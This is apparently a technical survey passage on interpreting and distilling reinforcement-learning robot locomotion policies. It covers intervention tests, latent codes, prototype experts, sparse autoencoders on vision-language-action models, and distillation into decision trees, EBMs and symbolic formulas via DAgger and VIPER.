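Researchers have three ways to find or build internal dimensions that have a meaning. They can compress the robot's state into a few numbers and train the policy with those as its input. They can train the policy under constraints that give its parts separate roles. Or they can search a trained network for units, or combinations of units, whose activity tracks something a person can name.

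All three approaches produce numbers with labels such as "forward speed" or "left foot down". The label "forward speed" may mean only that the number rises and falls with speed, or it may mean that the policy uses the number to control speed, which takes stronger evidence to show.

### Testing whether a policy uses a dimension

In a walking policy, a hidden unit's activations repeat with the stride, as do foot contact, knee angle and body height. The unit will therefore correlate with all three, even if later layers don't use its output.

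An intervention can separate correlation from use. The experimenter runs the robot, sets the number to a chosen value at every control step, lets the rest of the network compute as usual, and measures the change in motion:

$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}[m \mid \text{do}(z = v)] - \mathbb{E}[m]$$

Here $m$ is a measure of motion, such as average forward speed, and $z$ is the internal number. $\text{do}(z = v)$ means that the experimenter set $z$ to $v$ instead of waiting for that value to occur. The experimenter should also change randomly chosen units by the same amount, because almost any large disturbance makes a robot walk differently. If changing the "speed" number changes the robot's speed and changing random units does not, the policy's output depends on that number. Finding no effect is weaker evidence, since another unit may carry the same information.

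*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how misleading activity alone can be. It describes networks that play Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Only a handful of neurons in one layer were active in each network. The researchers removed those neurons and let the networks play again:

| Network | Active neurons in the layer | Score | Score without them |
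|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| B | 5 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| C | 2 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| D | 2 | 22.7 | 21.1 |

Networks B and C depended on their active neurons, but A and D hardly did, so interpreting the two active neurons in network D would explain almost nothing about how it played. A fifth network scored 21.1 with no active neurons, because its constant terms made it press "up" all the time.

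Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, added random perturbations to the actions of policies for a pendulum and a table-tennis robot, then fitted a simple causal model of how the perturbations affected total reward. This can show which deviations matter for success, but not which internal values produced the actions.

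### Controlling a biped from a compact code

Castillo, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Latent Space Representation for Robust Bipedal Locomotion Learning*, took the first route with Digit, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics. Digit's state in their simulation has 61 numbers, which describe the position and velocity of the body and joints. They compressed it with an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder $h$ turns the state $x$ into a short code $z$, and the decoder $d$ tries to rebuild the state from the code. Training reduces the rebuilding error:

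$$\sum_x \| x - d(h(x)) \|^2$$

The training data were 40,000 states recorded while an existing controller made the robot walk at speeds from 0.5 metres per second backwards to 1.0 forwards, with some sideways motion. Training took about ten minutes. Castillo and colleagues tried codes of 2, 4 and 8 numbers and found that the larger codes rebuilt the state little better than the smallest.

They then trained a walking policy by reinforcement learning. Fifty times a second, it receives the code, the commanded velocity, the difference between the robot's average velocity and the command, and its own previous action. It outputs four numbers, two for where the swinging foot should land (forwards and sideways) and two for correcting the body's velocity in the same directions. A conventional controller running at 1,000 Hz converts these into motor torques. An engineer can interpret a foot position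 much more easily than twenty joint commands, so the policy is readable partly because of its outputs, not just the code.

The policy followed commands from −0.75 to 1.4 metres per second, a wider range than the autoencoder's training data covered. A conventional planner could not keep a stable gait above 1.2 metres per second. When Castillo and colleagues plotted the codes with PCA, each walking speed occupied its own area of the plane for all three code sizes. In a PCA plot of the full state, the speeds overlapped with no clear structure.

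This comparison favours the code, because a two-dimensional plot shows all of a two-number code but discards 59 dimensions of the full state. The full state includes the body's velocity, so it contains the information about speed even though the plot doesn't show it.

The policy doesn't need the code to determine the robot's speed, either. If the command is 1.0 metres per second and the average velocity is 0.2 below it, the robot is averaging 0.8, and the policy receives both of those numbers directly. It could regulate speed even if the code contained no information about it. It might use the code for something else, such as the timing of the stride.

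An experimenter could test this by shifting the code towards the area for faster walking, leaving the other inputs alone, and checking whether the policy moved the foot's landing point. Castillo and colleagues did not try this, but they found that policies with different code sizes placed the foot in similar ways. They inferred that policies with larger codes learned to ignore the less important numbers. That is plausible, but policies can also produce similar steps while using all their inputs.

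### Building a policy from recorded postures

Castillo and colleagues made the policy's input smaller but left the policy itself a black box. Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, replaced the policy network with a short list of examples. Each example is a *prototype expert*, which pairs one recorded observation with one action. ("Expert" here means a small part of the policy, not an original network that a surrogate copies.) The policy compares the current observation $s$ with every prototype $s_i$ and blends their actions $a_i$ according to closeness:

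$$w_i = c_i \, e^{-\tau \|s - s_i\|^2}, \qquad a = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{1 + \sum_i w_i}$$

The weight $c_i$ of each prototype is learned in training, and $\tau$ is a fixed constant that sets how quickly a prototype's influence fades with distance. The 1 in the denominator is the weight of a default action of zero, so the output approaches zero when no prototype resembles the current observation. Suppose two prototypes have $w$ values of 3 and 1 and torques of 1 and −0.5 for the same joint. Their shares are 3/5 and 1/5, the default action gets the remaining 1/5, and the resulting torque is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

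The program trains the weights and actions with gradients, as in an ordinary network. It chooses the prototypes by randomly searching the observations the robot has made. The search favours well-spread sets and rejects any swap that would change the policy too much at once.

On Ant, ten prototypes were enough for the policy to learn to walk. This policy has 378 trainable parameters, compared with 6,544 in the baseline network. On HalfCheetah, Akrour and colleagues identified four of the ten prototypes as important, mainly by how strongly they were active. Across these four, one leg pushes off, then the other, and the legs then extend for landing in the opposite order. To see what a prototype does, a person can start the simulator in its posture and apply its action for five steps.

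These units resemble the phases that Yasui and colleagues found by clustering, but here they are part of the controller. Each prototype's share of each torque can be calculated exactly, so no separate test is needed to check whether the policy uses it. The weakness is the measure of closeness. It adds up differences in angles and speeds, so two postures that look alike to a person may be far apart for the policy.

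The method also performed worse when it was made easier to read. With its largest sets of prototypes, it beat PPO on five of seven tasks and TRPO, a related training algorithm, on two. With the small sets that people can inspect easily, it lost to both algorithms on all seven. On Walker2D, even with 40 prototypes, the robot stood but did not walk.

Akrour and colleagues also let the gradient adjust the prototypes freely. With an added constraint that kept the policy exploring, this usually scored higher than their own method. But the HalfCheetah prototypes included bodies that passed through themselves, and nobody could relate them to the gait. Their own method is readable because it restricts the prototypes to postures that occurred.

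### Concepts, clusters and modules

A *concept bottleneck* keeps the neural network but makes it pass through named values. The first part of the network predicts concepts from the observation, such as which feet are on the ground, and the second part computes the action from those predictions alone. Training adds a penalty for wrong predictions to the usual reinforcement-learning loss:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \sum_k (\hat{c}_k - c_k)^2$$

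Here $c_k$ is the true value of concept $k$, $\hat{c}_k$ is the predicted value, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight concept accuracy gets. This design makes it easy for an engineer to intervene, for example by overwriting "left front foot down" with "left front foot up" and watching what the robot does.

This approach needs a label for every concept throughout training. A simulator supplies foot contacts automatically, but someone still has to choose the concepts, and the second part of the network has no access to anything they leave out. For example, a policy with four contact values and no measure of body tilt would have trouble balancing. The concept names can also be unreliable, because the difference between contact scores of 0.81 and 0.83 might carry information about something other than contact.

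In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and colleagues (2024) added a clustering module to a game-playing network instead of using predefined labels. A small network maps each state's activations to a point on a plane, with a loss that keeps nearby activations close together. A second component places a set of markers on the plane and assigns each point to the nearest one. The policy receives that marker's number as an extra input, so the clusters form while the policy is learning.

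Zhang and colleagues hired 15 people to watch clips grouped by cluster and rate three statements about how interpretable the groups were. Average ratings were above 4 out of 5 for all three statements in two games and for one statement in a third. They conclude that such networks naturally group situations by meaning. But their training loss also makes the clusters denser, and a t-SNE map of the same kind of network without the module showed no clear clusters. The ratings support the module better than the claim about ordinary networks. They also don't show what the cluster number contributes to the policy's actions, which researchers could test by swapping it for another during play.

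Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, did run intervention tests, though in small grid worlds and not on robots. They gave every neuron a position on a plane and penalised connections according to strength and length:

$$L_{cc} = \lambda \sum_{i,j} \log\big( (d_{ij} - d_s)\,|w_{ij}| + 1 \big)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and $d_s$ adjusts how much distance counts relative to strength. The program also occasionally swaps neurons' positions to shorten the important connections. As the penalty increases, most weights disappear and the network separates into clusters. An algorithm finds these clusters from the remaining connections and from which neurons are active together.

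Each module handled movement along one axis. When Soligo and colleagues disabled a module by setting all its parameters to −50, forward and backward moves fell by 83% in one network, and up and down moves fell by 95% in another. In the second network, up and down moves originally succeeded 37 times for every failure. The ratio fell to 9 to 1 when they disabled the module, and to 1 to 103 when they reversed the sign of its parameters. The module therefore affected which way the agent moved along the axis, as well as how often.

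The separation was less clean under a weaker penalty, where disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91% but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%. At the point where modules appeared, the average return had dropped by about 12% in the two tasks with moving obstacles and by 0.8% in a simpler task. Training took 17% longer, but the finished networks were roughly a tenth of the original size or smaller.

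The same penalty exposed a fault in a network that played Pong. The network had strong connections to the opponent's position, which is informative only because the standard opponent follows the ball. Soligo and colleagues note that Delfosse and colleagues had already observed this in their 2024 work on concept bottlenecks. Retraining without that input made the policy robust to other opponents and reduced performance only slightly.

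### Matching neurons to what the robot is doing

When the policy already exists, the researcher has to look for meaning in whatever training produced. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, matched single neurons to conditions on the robot's state, in three steps:

1. Run the policy and record the state and the value of each neuron.
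2. For each neuron, fit a decision tree that predicts its value from the state. Each path through the tree is a condition, such as a back thigh angle below one threshold and a front shin speed above another.
3. Fit a classifier that works in the opposite direction and infers the path from the neuron's value.

They scored how neatly the neurons matched the conditions. Their most useful score, the mutual information gap, asks for each condition $P_k$ how much more the best neuron reveals about it than the second-best neuron does:

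$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(z^{\text{best}}; P_k) - I(z^{\text{second}}; P_k)}{H(P_k)}$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, and $H$ is entropy. The version Wang and colleagues used also corrects for overlapping conditions. A score near 1 would mean that each condition had its own neuron.

Wang and colleagues tested six kinds of small network on HalfCheetah. The neural circuit policy, a sparsely connected design, had the best readability score at 0.216, while the others ranged from 0.145 to 0.188. It also had the highest average return, so readability did not reduce performance in this case. One of its neurons followed the phases of the gait. Another peaked when a foot touched down too early or the cheetah began to flip forward, and the researchers suggest monitoring such neurons to detect failures.

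Even the best score is far from 1. On another of their measures, when they inferred a condition from a neuron's value in the neural circuit policy, only 59% of the condition's threshold tests were true of the robot at that moment, and the other five designs did worse. All of these scores come from recordings, so they measure how closely neurons follow the robot's state, not how they affect its movement. The same limit applies to the "speed axes" that Rush and colleagues found in their simulated ANYmal, the directions in the network's memory along which average activity varies most between walking speeds.

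In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) matched neurons to quantities such as speed, height and yaw rate (how fast the robot turns left or right), then overwrote them. They recorded each hidden neuron alongside these quantities, split the recordings into short windows and computed how strongly each frequency was present in each window. For each quantity, they picked the neuron with the most similar frequency pattern.

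The timing of the two signals then gives the direction of the effect. If $p$ is the average phase difference between them, in radians, the coefficient is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{2|p|}{\pi}$$

The coefficient $\rho$ is 1 when the unit and the quantity rise together, 0 when they are a quarter of a cycle apart, and −1 when one rises as the other falls. To change the quantity, the program replaces the unit's output with a constant $c\rho$. People usually choose the size $c$ by trying values and watching the robot.

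In one experiment, a simulated A1 had learned to cross rough ground without sensing its surroundings. In a new environment full of obstacles, it covered an average distance of 6.55 on its own. When people steered it with a keyboard that activated the units for yaw and speed, it reached 16.94, close to the 18.64 of a policy trained with vision in that environment. Li and colleagues also made a simulated two-legged robot, Cassie, crouch, jump and do a backflip, although it had been trained only to move forward.

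The A1 result depends on both the units and the skill of the person steering. An experiment on ANYmal isolates the effect of the units better, because a simple feedback loop rather than a person adjusted the yaw unit to make the robot face a target direction. The loop was about as precise as the policy's own heading command, which shows that adjusting the unit turns the robot.

The unit can therefore be used to turn the robot, but the policy may not normally use it to turn. Li and colleagues held the unit at a constant value they chose because it worked, and the unit might never stay at such a value in ordinary walking. To learn about its normal role, an experimenter could freeze it at its average value and then command a turn. If the robot turned as well as before, the policy would have another way to turn.

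### Sparse autoencoders on vision-language-action models

Searching unit by unit works badly if each unit mixes several quantities. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for directions instead, meaning fixed combinations of units. Unlike Digit's autoencoder, it makes the description longer. It rebuilds the activations $x$ of one layer as a sum of learned directions $u_i$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i$$

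The strengths $\alpha_i$ cannot be negative, and the second term of the loss pushes most of them to zero, so only a few directions, called features, are active at any moment. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one thing.

Researchers developed this tool for language models. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (September 2025) noted that relatively little work had yet examined the inside of robot networks. Most later work concerns vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and usually control a robot arm. These models learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, so they are not reinforcement-learning controllers in the usual sense, but the search works the same way on any layer of activations.

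The most thorough test so far is by Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They fitted sparse autoencoders to three such models, with four times as many features as the layer has units. Before looking at any feature, they fixed a list of concepts, some describing the present, such as "bowl grasped", and others the next action, such as "arm moves down". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true almost every time the feature was active. The name then had to hold at least 90% of the time on new recordings.

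For a model called OpenVLA, the new recordings included unfamiliar starting positions and a task not used in the fitting. The features' names still applied in these recordings, whereas no single neurons, random directions or features from an untrained copy of the model qualified for a name.

Ahmed and colleagues then held individual features at a high value while the simulated arm moved. For 12 of 14 motion concepts on OpenVLA, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Random directions and other features held at the same multiple of their maximum had little effect. This is the strongest evidence in this literature that named internal quantities drive a robot's motion, because they tested the names on new data, intervened on the features and included a control.

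In a second model, π0.5, holding the feature for movement in the positive x direction *reduced* such movement from 36% of steps to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. The feature's name was accurate as a prediction, since the feature was active when the arm was about to move that way. But an operator who turned it up to move the arm in that direction would have sent it the opposite way. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal for every internal direction that predicted the decision, including ones found with labelled data, and attribute it to how π0.5 encodes its actions.

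Researchers disagree about how common meaningful features are. Ahmed and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues (2026) found most features in OpenVLA and π0.5 to be memorised, meaning they responded only to a narrow set of scenes. At most one in ten features was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200 were. Ahmed and colleagues blame the procedure, which averaged the activations for all parts of the image and instruction before fitting. The two results may not conflict, because a set of thousands of features can include many general ones even if the great majority are narrow.

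Ahmed and colleagues also list *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) and *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) among the studies that check a feature's meaning by holding it fixed while the robot runs. Ahmed's and Li's groups both ran their own interventions only in simulation.

Named features have been more useful for detecting failures than for explaining them. On π0.5 in simulation, a monitor that used only named features caught 99% of failures and gave false alarms in 3% of successful runs, while a monitor that used all the activations caught 95% and gave false alarms in 6%. But on OpenVLA, when a language model wrote diagnoses from the features, it identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. The list of concepts did not cover enough stages of the task to distinguish the types of failure.

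Labels are also harder to get outside the simulator. For a physical arm, Ahmed and colleagues had to derive them from joint positions, sensors in the hand and outlines of objects in the camera images. A legged robot would need comparable measurements of foot contact and body speed.

### Retraining changes the code

A name given to a neuron applies only to the trained network that contains it. If the policy is retrained with a different random seed, neuron 3 in the new network has no particular relation to neuron 3 in the old one. The Freeway networks even differed in whether their active neurons mattered.

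The two-number code for Digit has the same problem. If the code is rotated and the decoder undoes the rotation, the reconstruction error stays the same, so training doesn't favour one pair of axes over another. The first number could therefore mean different things in two training runs, even if both capture the same information about walking.

Some published evidence of stability does not show whether features or clusters would persist if the policy were retrained. Ahmed and colleagues fitted two sparse autoencoders to the same OpenVLA network from different random starts and found that they shared 81 to 83% of their named features. Zhang and colleagues' map is a fixed function once training ends, so it stayed the same when they halved the number of states or changed the random seed for plotting, whereas t-SNE maps changed drastically.

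Prototypes are easier to compare between runs because each one is a posture described by the robot's joint angles and speeds. An engineer can check whether the lists from two runs both contain a landing posture. To match neurons, modules or sparse features, the engineer has to compare what they respond to and what happens when they are changed, which means repeating the naming and intervention tests after every retraining.

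## Copying the network into trees, additive models and formulas

Neurons and features can change meaning with every retraining, so many researchers distil the policy into a tree, an additive model or a formula instead of interpreting the network's internals. They can rerun the fitting program after each retraining, but someone still has to read the new surrogate.

Fitting a surrogate model, or *student*, to recorded observations and actions is a routine statistical task. The hard part is choosing which observations to record, because the robot will produce different observations when the student controls it.

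### Why copying recorded actions fails

The simplest procedure is *behavioural cloning*, which trains the student only on recordings of the expert in control. The student may match the expert closely on those observations. But once the student takes control, its first error leaves the robot in a slightly different posture from those in the recordings. Its next action is then less reliable and takes the robot further from the recorded postures.

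Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, a run lasts $T$ steps, and the student picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ on observations from the expert's runs. The total cost $J$ then satisfies

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

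One factor of $T$ counts the steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other counts the steps it can affect. In a run of 1,000 steps with a mistake rate of one in 10,000, the expected extra loss would be 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step. The bound allows 100, and in some known problems the loss does grow with the square of $T$.

Recording the expert for longer does not necessarily help. In one of Ross and colleagues' experiments, a person steered a kart around a floating track in a racing game, and a linear controller learned to copy the steering from low-resolution images. The copy kept falling off the track however many laps they recorded, because a good driver's laps are all alike and contain few recoveries from mistakes. A copy of a Super Mario player got stuck against obstacles for a similar reason. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so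 the recording had no examples of Mario standing right against one.

### DAgger: labelling the student's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Run the expert and record its observations and actions.
2. Fit the student to all the data collected so far.
3. Let the student take control, and record the observations it reaches.
4. Work out what the expert would have done at each of those observations, and add the new pairs to the data.
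5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the student that does best in test runs.

The student's actions determine where the robot goes, but the expert always supplies the labels. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) compares the expert's job to answering "Do I agree with the learner's action?" and correcting the action if not. This is tedious for a human, but a neural-network expert can label thousands of observations in moments, which makes DAgger well suited to distillation.

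In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 observations. After 15 rounds the copy no longer fell off the track.

With enough rounds, the guarantee becomes

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + \text{constant}$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any student of the chosen type can achieve on the observations collected over $N$ rounds. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover from any stumble within a few steps, $u$ is small and the total cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If a stumble always ends in a fall, $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left in the run, and the new bound is no better than the old one.

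DAgger also can't compensate for a student model that is too simple. If no tree of the permitted size comes close to the expert, $\varepsilon_N$ stays large however many rounds it runs. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) makes this criticism of distilled trees in general.

### VIPER: weighting the moments that matter

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally serious. For a running robot, however, a wrong torque may be harmless in mid-air but cause a fall just before landing. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that uses the expert's estimates of future reward to tell such moments apart.

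It relies on the Q-function $Q(s, a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the expert from then on. $V(s)$ is the return to expect if the expert chooses the first action too. Each recorded state gets the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

which is the cost of the worst possible action there. In each round, VIPER draws a training sample in proportion to these weights and fits an ordinary decision tree to it. Suppose a cart is balancing a pole, and the expert expects a return of 100. If the worst push would still lead to 98, the weight is 2. If it would drop the pole and lead to 5, the weight is 95, so that state appears in the sample nearly 48 times as often.

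Bastani and colleagues use an artificial example to show why counting disagreements can mislead. In a corridor, the expert walks left and turns down at one spot to collect a reward. A student that always walks left earns nothing, even though it agrees with the expert everywhere except at that spot. Another student always walks right and disagrees almost everywhere, but reaches a different reward nearly as large.

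On the Atari game Pong, the weighting made the trees much smaller. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, and DAgger needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that VIPER's trees are still not the smallest possible for their performance.

A distilled tree can match the network's test score and still fail where the network does not. Bastani and colleagues distilled a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, and both tree and network played perfectly in tests. They then used a program that checks logical formulas to search for starting positions from which the tree would lose. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position. After they added one more condition at the top of the tree, the program proved that the tree never loses. They wanted trees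 mainly because equivalent checks on networks are much slower or impractical.

VIPER's weight is easy to compute only when the policy chooses from a short list of actions. In Pong, the program compares three values of $Q$ and takes the lowest. On HalfCheetah, it would have to search a continuous six-dimensional range of torques for every recorded state. The expert also rarely or never tried the worst torques, so the formula relies on the least reliable estimates of $Q$. The theory doesn't suit continuous actions either, because it treats each action as either the same as the expert's or different, and two real-valued torques are almost never identical. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) left the weighted method out of their robot experiments because their experts used continuous actions.

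Trees can handle continuous actions. Bastani and colleagues distilled a HalfCheetah policy into a tree that earned a reward of 4,014, against the network's 4,189, although they do not explain how they weighted the tree's training data. The tree had 9,757 nodes, and a binary tree of that size has 4,879 leaves. A person could trace a single action through perhaps a dozen threshold tests but could not read the whole policy.

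### Distilling the gaits of a quadruped

Acero and Li gave the first demonstration on quadruped gaits. Each of their four A1 experts took 205 simulated hours to train, but distillation needed only ten minutes of data per gait (30 episodes of 1,000 control steps).

Acero and Li had to change DAgger to make this work. In its simplest version, the student takes full control after the first round, and Ross and colleagues reported that this often works best. On the A1 it led to unstable gaits, probably because a robot controlled by a poor student soon falls, so the recordings contain a lot of falling and little walking. Acero and Li think that many more episodes might have solved the problem, but that running them would have been impractical.

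They made the expert and the student take turns instead. In episode $k$, the expert acts once every $n$ steps, where $n$ is $k/4$ rounded up, and the student acts the rest of the time. The expert therefore has full control for the first four episodes, acts on every second step for the next four, and acts on only one step in eight by the last two. The expert still labels every observation, whichever of them acted.

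Acero and Li fitted gradient boosting machines (boosted trees), EBMs with pairwise terms and formulas to these data. This table gives the R-squared of each on test data, and the reward of the boosted trees when they controlled the robot alone:

| Gait | Boosted trees | EBM | Formulas | Boosted trees' reward compared with the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.681 | more than 10% higher |
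| Trot | 0.986 | 0.991 | 0.733 | 3% higher |
| Pace | 0.975 | 0.982 | 0.733 | 2% higher |
| Bound | 0.954 | 0.964 | 0.656 | nearly 7% higher |

The EBMs made the same gains as the boosted trees on trot, pace and bound. Acero and Li attribute the gains mainly to better tracking of the commanded speed and turning rate. The students were trained only to imitate the expert, so the gains are a by-product. Fitting a simpler model may have averaged out some jitter in the expert's commands.

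The test was also narrower than the experts' training. The experts had learned to follow forward speeds from −1 to 1 metre per second, but the distillation data covered only four commands, from 0 to 0.75, so the copies had no examples of walking backwards.

Acero and Li say their work is the first to show that interpretable models can serve as locomotion policies. Bastani and colleagues' HalfCheetah tree is arguably an earlier case, although it was too large to read. Acero and Li's boosted trees may also be too large to read. They used the default settings of a standard software library, which build 100 trees for each output, or 1,200 for the A1's twelve joints. Marton, Grams and colleagues (*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, 2024) exclude such collections from their comparison because they do not consider policies with hundreds of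 trees interpretable. By that standard, only the EBMs in Acero and Li's study were both readable and able to walk.

### How a one-step error becomes a fall

The formulas' R-squared of about 0.7 still leaves large errors. The typical error, as a fraction of the normal variation in the expert's commands, is $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$. For the walking gait, this is 0.56 for the formulas and 0.15 for the EBM. If a joint's target angle varies by 0.2 radians around its average, the formula is typically wrong by 0.11 radians, which changes the torque by about 2.3 newton-metres at the A1's position gain of 20. The EBM's error changes it by about 0.6 newton-metres.

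What happens next depends on how the surrogate responds to the resulting deviation. As a simple illustration, let $e_t$ be the robot's distance from the expert's path at step $t$, and suppose that under the formula

$$e_{t+1} = 1.2\,e_t + 0.1$$

Each step adds a new error of 0.1, and the multiplier of 1.2 increases the existing deviation by a fifth. After 10 steps, or 0.2 seconds on the A1, the deviation is 2.6, which is 26 times the error of a single step. If the multiplier were 0.5, the deviation would never exceed 0.2.

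Now suppose the expert occasionally takes a step in place of the formula, halving the deviation each time. If it acts on every fourth step, the formula's three steps multiply the deviation by 1.73 and the expert's step reduces that to 0.86, so the robot stays near its path. If it acts on every fifth step, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.04 every five steps, and the robot drifts away until it falls.

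These numbers are invented, but Acero and Li's formulas gave similar results. When the expert acted on every second step, the mixture earned 12% more reward than the expert alone on pace and 10% more on bound. Reward dropped quickly once the expert acted on fewer than one step in four on pace and bound, or one in six on walk and trot. Without the expert, all four gaits soon broke down.

R-squared measures the size of the new errors but gives little information about the multiplier, so it can't show whether a surrogate will correct a deviation or amplify it. This could explain why the boosted trees earned a higher walking reward than the expert despite having a slightly lower R-squared than the EBM. It also helps to explain DAgger's success, because the observations DAgger adds come from runs that have already gone off course and so include examples of how the expert recovers.

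Errors in the A1 policy can also spread through its input, which includes the policy's previous action. A wrong command therefore becomes part of the next observation even before the leg has moved.

Kohler and colleagues compared plain copying with DAgger on a much larger scale. They distilled existing expert networks into about 40,000 students, including linear policies, trees and very small networks. Roughly 5,000 of these were for simulated robots in MuJoCo, the physics simulator used for HalfCheetah, and most of the rest were for simpler control tasks. DAgger students got more reward on average than students trained by plain copying. They almost always matched the experts on the simple tasks but did worse than them on average on the MuJoCo robots.

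That average includes students too small to be expected to succeed, such as trees with four nodes. Even the largest trees had only 128 nodes, compared with 9,757 in Bastani and colleagues' HalfCheetah tree. The shortfall is therefore partly due to the size limits Kohler and colleagues set, and it does not rule out a good copy of any particular robot's policy.

The choice of inputs can also make a policy harder to copy. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) converted networks that played Pong into if-then rules. The score fell from 17.4 to 4.8 with a full set of inputs describing the objects on screen, but only from 19.0 to 15.0 with a reduced set. They found the trend less clear on the game Boxing, where the rules made from the full set kept more of the network's score.

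### What the copies explained

Acero and Li ranked the boosted trees' inputs in two ways. *Feature importance* adds up how much each input's threshold tests improve the fit. *Permutation importance* shuffles one input's values across the recorded moments and measures how much worse the predictions become. The two methods mostly agreed on the top input for each joint, which was usually a previous action. For example, the walking policy's next hip target depended most on the previous hip targets. The policy's memory of the current stage of the stride often came next. In pacing, however, foot height ranked first for some of the hip joints.

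"The hip moved because of where it was last told to move" is a poor explanation of walking. The ranking may say more about the control rate than about the gait. At 50 Hz, a joint target usually changes little from one step to the next, so the last one is a good guess for the next one. If the target followed a smooth sine wave with a half-second stride, a straight-line fit to the previous target alone would reach an R-squared of

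$$\cos^2(360°/25) \approx 0.94$$

The A1's commands are probably rougher than this, since the formulas could also use the previous action but reached only about 0.7. Acero and Li do not report how well the previous action alone predicts the next one, so it is hard to tell how much of the EBM's 0.979 comes from modelling the gait.

The individual curves and maps of an EBM can be more informative than the ranking. In the trotting EBM for the front-left hip, one pairwise term combines the hind-right thigh's previous target with its actual angle. It contributes almost nothing unless the two have opposite signs. A positive target with a negative angle raises the hip target, and the reverse lowers it. Opposite signs suggest that the thigh is lagging well behind its command, perhaps because the leg is carrying weight. The term may therefore act as an indirect load sensor, which an engineer could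 test.

A more serious problem is that the boosted trees and the EBMs ranked the inputs differently for the same gait. Both kinds of model matched the expert closely, but at least one ranking must be wrong about which inputs the expert relies on most. Acero and Li conclude that the importance of an input varies with the type of model.

This happens because many of the A1's inputs carry overlapping information. Suppose that two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are nearly equal throughout the recordings, and that the expert's action is simply $x_1$. Then these three surrogates fit equally well:

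$$a = x_1, \qquad a = x_2, \qquad a = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$$

The first attributes the whole effect to $x_1$, the second attributes it all to $x_2$, and the third splits it between them. We can't tell from the recordings which is right, so the choice depends on the fitting procedure. A tree tends to split on whichever input separates the data slightly better, after which the other input adds little. The usual procedure for fitting an EBM makes small adjustments for each input in turn, which tends to divide the effect between them.

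The three surrogates also behave differently when a joint's actual angle diverges from its previous target. The two are normally close, but they diverge when the leg hits an obstacle, and this is when it matters most which input a surrogate uses.

Researchers can check the ranking by changing the expert network's inputs one at a time and measuring how its output changes, concentrating on moments when inputs that usually move together diverge. If the network responded to $x_1$ and not to $x_2$, the second surrogate would be wrong as an explanation even with a perfect R-squared on the recordings. The same check would be useful for the EBMs that Yasui and colleagues fitted to each phase of HalfCheetah's run.

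### How a program finds a formula

*Symbolic regression* is a search for a formula that fits data, in which the program chooses the formula's structure as well as its numbers. The user supplies a list of permitted operators and a limit on complexity. Acero and Li allowed addition, subtraction, multiplication, squares, cubes, sines and the S-shaped function tanh. Most programs then search by imitating evolution:

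1. Generate a population of random formulas, such as $2\theta + \omega$, where $\theta$ is an angle and $\omega$ is its speed.
2. Score each one by its error on the recorded pairs.
3. Copy the better formulas with random changes. The program might replace $\omega$ with $\sin \omega$, change a plus sign to a multiplication sign, or swap parts between two formulas.
4. Adjust the constants, discard formulas that exceed the complexity limit, and repeat.

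The search usually returns the best formula at each level of complexity, up to a limit the user chooses. A low limit gives a readable formula that may fit badly. Acero and Li set their complexity limit at 90, so the formulas would have been hard to read even if they had worked. They ran the search for 20 iterations and think more might have helped, but the search was slow. The choice of operators may also have contributed to the failure, because a leg needs different commands in the air and on the ground, and none of the permitted operators switches abruptly between two behaviours, although a steep tanh comes close.

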